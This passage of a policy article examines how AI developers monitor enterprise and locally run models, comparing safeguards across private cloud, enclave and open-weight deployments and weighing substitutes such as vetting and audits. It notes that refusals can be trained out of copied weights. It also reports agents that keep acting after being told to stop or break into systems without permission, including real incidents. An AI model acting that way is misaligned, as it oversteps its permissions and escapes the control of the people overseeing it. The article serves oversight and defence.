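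The new arrangements also let OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff normally cannot review. It may instead keep the exchanges that its classifiers flag and let staff read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. A lawyer working alone may hold information as sensitive as a bank's and still have to accept data retention.

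### How software can read what staff cannot

Both companies promise that their staff will not see the stored conversations, but their software still has to read them. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that a program must decrypt text before scanning it, wherever the text is.

Customer-managed keys limit this access but do not remove it. If opening a record requires both OpenAI's key and the customer's, the customer has to let the monitoring system use its key, much as Bedrock's customers do for their stored models. The customer could withdraw that permission, but would presumably lose the right to use the model under zero retention.

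Running the monitoring program in an enclave would be a stronger barrier, because the customer could check which program was reading the text. Tetali argues that outsiders can audit the guarantees of this approach better than a written policy, but calls it an open area of exploration. OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing and Private Inference, the enclave service it is testing, together as one business package. Unless the monitoring itself runs in an enclave that the customer can check, the customer relies on OpenAI's internal access controls.

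Even in an enclave, whoever can change the monitoring program can make it report more than a category and a severity. Customers should therefore ask who approves updates and whether anyone outside the company examines them. According to DeepLearning.AI, in early September neither company had published its exact criteria for judging something unsafe or an independent audit of its design.

Moving the records into the customer's storage also shifts some of the legal risk to the customer. An opponent in a lawsuit can demand the records from the customer, which previously had no such archive unless it kept its own logs. Neither company had said whether a court hearing a case against the AI company could also obtain the records, a question raised in the DeepLearning.AI article. Under the CLOUD Act, for example, a US court might have to decide whether a provider "controls" text that only its software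 can read. The 30-day minimum could also conflict with a protective order that requires a law firm to delete confidential documents sooner.

### Which safeguards survive in each deployment

The table shows what usually remains of a developer's safeguards in each arrangement. The enclave column assumes a hosted closed model, and the next column assumes an isolated network.

| Safeguard | Private cloud | Enclave | Installed closed model | Open weights, run locally |
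|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first, but the user can train them away |
| Classifier that blocks requests | Yes | If the approved program includes one | If the developer supplies one; updates arrive slowly | Only if the customer adds one |
| Cross-session monitoring | Yes, though ordinary zero retention severely limits it | Possible, with encrypted records and limited alerts | Only by the customer | Only by the customer |
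| Review by the provider's staff | Sometimes | No, if staff cannot read prompts | No | No |
| Account suspension | Yes | Yes | No; the licence may expire | No |
| Lessons for the developer | Some | Alert categories | What the customer reports | What users publish |

Deployments in the same column can differ as much as those in different columns. For example, AWS operates the machines in its AI Factories, so more safeguards could remain in place there than on an isolated server. A company that hosts an open-weight model in an enclave may choose to run no filters.

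The provider of a closed model loses the most oversight when the model moves from an enclave service to an isolated server. In an enclave, the provider can detect that something is wrong without reading the text, and can then suspend the account. On an isolated server, as with Claude Gov, it can't detect problems or suspend accounts.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals. A dishonest employee who can only use Bonn's chat page has to get past the model's refusals and any filters the hospital has installed, but one who can copy the weights to another computer can retrain the model not to refuse and run it there without the filters. An organisation that runs an open-weight model should therefore control access to the files as well as to the chat page, although this offers little protection if the employee can download the same model at home.

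### When the agent itself misbehaves

Monitoring can also catch an agent that goes beyond what an honest user asked for. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Pogorelec reports that EFS can help identify agents that exploit software vulnerabilities to get into internal databases or outside systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

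A provider has an advantage in safety monitoring because it serves many customers. If the same new model starts misusing passwords at five companies, the provider can recognise a fault in the model. Each company on its own might dismiss the behaviour as the result of a bad prompt or a careless setting.

When an organisation runs an agent locally, it has to detect misbehaviour itself, but it has some information that a provider may lack. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to draft discharge letters for 40 patients. The hospital knows which 40 records the agent needs and can log every record the agent opens. Opening a 41st is suspicious even if the agent's written explanation sounds reasonable. The safest design gives the agent its own account with access to only those 40 records, so it cannot open another without bypassing an access control.

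An isolated network prevents a misbehaving agent from attacking other organisations over the internet, but the agent can still delete the hospital's files or alter a patient's record. The logs should be on a machine that the agent cannot change, and a person on duty should be able to stop the agent without its cooperation.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI had its own logs and experts on its models, yet two weeks passed between its second alert and the investigation that led to Hugging Face. A hospital with one overworked security officer could easily take longer.

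EFS gives customers similar work even though Anthropic or a cloud company runs the detection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the Hamburg firm's roughly 50,000 monthly requests, the firm would get about 50 false alerts a month. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than 12 hours. The reports contain no prompts, so someone would also have to find the original conversations, and the firm would need an investigator with permission to read the criminal files.

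### Does strict monitoring drive users away?

One argument against strict monitoring is that it pushes legitimate users to models that nobody monitors. A bank that won't let a provider keep its data for 30 days might install an open-weight model instead, and the provider's classifiers would no longer screen its use either. The retention requirement would then have reduced the total amount of monitoring.

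The events of 2026 support the first half of this argument better than the second. Businesses did decline Fable 5, but they could stay with older Claude models under zero retention or buy from OpenAI, and in either case a provider would still check each request. Hugging Face did switch to a local model, but because hosted models refused its requests. There is no good count of organisations that moved to local models because of the retention rule.

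The switch would also be less harmful than it first appears, because a bank that drafts loan letters with an unmonitored model is not trying to attack anyone. The bank would mainly lose its own protection against stolen logins, dishonest employees and misbehaving agents. It could replace some of that protection with its own controls.

Another argument is that large, known institutions are not the main threat. A bank has signed a contract, is regulated and can be sued, so a provider might reasonably monitor it less closely than a new, anonymous account paid for with a prepaid card.

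Exempting a bank from monitoring works only while its credentials are secure, because anyone who steals them gets the same exemption. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has found involved stolen or misused credentials from enterprise customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Sending the alert to the bank works well for this particular problem because the bank can find out whether the employee was working that night, while the provider can see only that an account has begun asking unusual questions at 3 a.m. The bank's staff can also tell a security tester from an intruder, which was impossible in the earlier calculation however many signals were added. A local model reduces the danger further because a thief usually has to get into the organisation's network to use it, whereas a stolen key to a hosted model may work from anywhere.

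The same arrangement fails if the institution itself is responsible for the misuse. A company that wanted to spy on a competitor, or a ministry that wanted to search its citizens' messages unlawfully, would review the alerts about its own conduct. OpenAI's scheme offers some protection because OpenAI still learns the category and severity and can decide whether to suspend the account. But it would have to decide without the evidence, and the customer would have an incentive to describe the work as legitimate.

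### What monitoring can still delay

Another objection is that monitoring achieves little, because attackers can use open-weight models that no provider can monitor. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave this some support on 24 November 2026, when it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models.

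The second part of that finding suggests that monitoring still matters. Some attackers apparently thought hosted models were worth accessing illegally, although they may have wanted convenience as much as greater capability. A provider that monitors across sessions might notice a resold account.

Open-weight models also reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. Defenders can use those months to fix security flaws, but a hospital that installs no updates gains nothing from the delay. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new closed model helps companies find security flaws in their software, and the companies halve the number still unfixed every two months. If attackers get an equally capable open model after three months, about 35% of the flaws remain. If they get it after six months, 12.5% remain.

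If hospitals and banks cannot accept the retention rule for the strongest closed model, they cannot use that model to fix their own systems during the months when attackers have the most difficulty getting a comparable one. EFS and Private Safety Processing could therefore improve security by letting more defenders use the model, even if they catch somewhat less misuse than full retention with human review.

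The delay also helps more against some dangers than others. A company can patch a known software flaw in days, but governments would need far longer to prepare for a new pathogen, so a few months might help them much less. EFS screens for both cyberattacks and attempts to develop biological weapons, and a decision to relax monitoring for one should not automatically apply to the other.

### What could stand in for provider monitoring

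The most direct substitute is for customers to monitor themselves and let an outsider check that they do. Large companies already monitor their staff for insider threats, and the banks that helped design EFS wanted their own trained people to do the reviewing. The outside check is less developed. OpenAI began admitting outside assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems, and they will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring.

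Assessors at OpenAI could check whether its alerts work and reveal only what the company promises, but they could not find out whether a customer ignores the alerts. That would require an auditor on the customer's side, who could run a harmless drill in which a test account behaves as if it had been stolen, and measure how long the security team takes to respond. The drill would also work with a local model, and the auditor would not have to read confidential prompts. But the customer would have to consent, and a small firm may not be able to afford it.

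Vetting users in advance is already common. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, while anyone can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. As with trusted access for security teams, the developer relies partly on knowing who the customer is. Vetting handles the problem of the 50 security testers better than more monitoring would. It can't confirm who is using the account six months later, so it works best with alerts about stolen credentials. A developer that lets anyone download its weights can't vet users.

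Safeguards in the weights stay with the model wherever it runs, but current evidence suggests that they are only a partial defence. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its ability to write exploits. The earlier Kimi K3 complied with government testers' requests for help with attacks.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is probably more durable than teaching the model to refuse. To undo a refusal, a user only has to change the model's behaviour, but to restore missing knowledge, they have to find it and train the model on it. However, leaving the knowledge out also withholds it from legitimate defenders.

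A developer loses full control of an open-weight model once it releases the weights. Until then, it can publish the weights, delay them, publish a weaker version or keep the model hosted. Closed developers now make some of these decisions more formally. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and committed to publishing reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of new models in August over safety concerns.

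Such policies bind only the companies that adopt them. If one developer withholds its weights and a competitor publishes an equally capable model a week later, the policy has delayed access by only a week. Withholding weights achieves more when the developer is well ahead of its competitors. A cautious developer should also assess an open release more strictly than a hosted one, because it can add a classifier to a hosted model later but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

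Of these substitutes, only stronger defences work whichever model the attacker uses. The British agency found that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only attacks that were detected.

The difficulty now is installing updates quickly enough. Lee turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a company cannot safely leave an update for next month. A hospital with a limited budget might reduce its risk more by installing updates within days than by buying a more elaborate monitor for its own language model. It would still need some monitoring of its staff and agents, since patching a server does not stop users from misusing records they are authorised to open.
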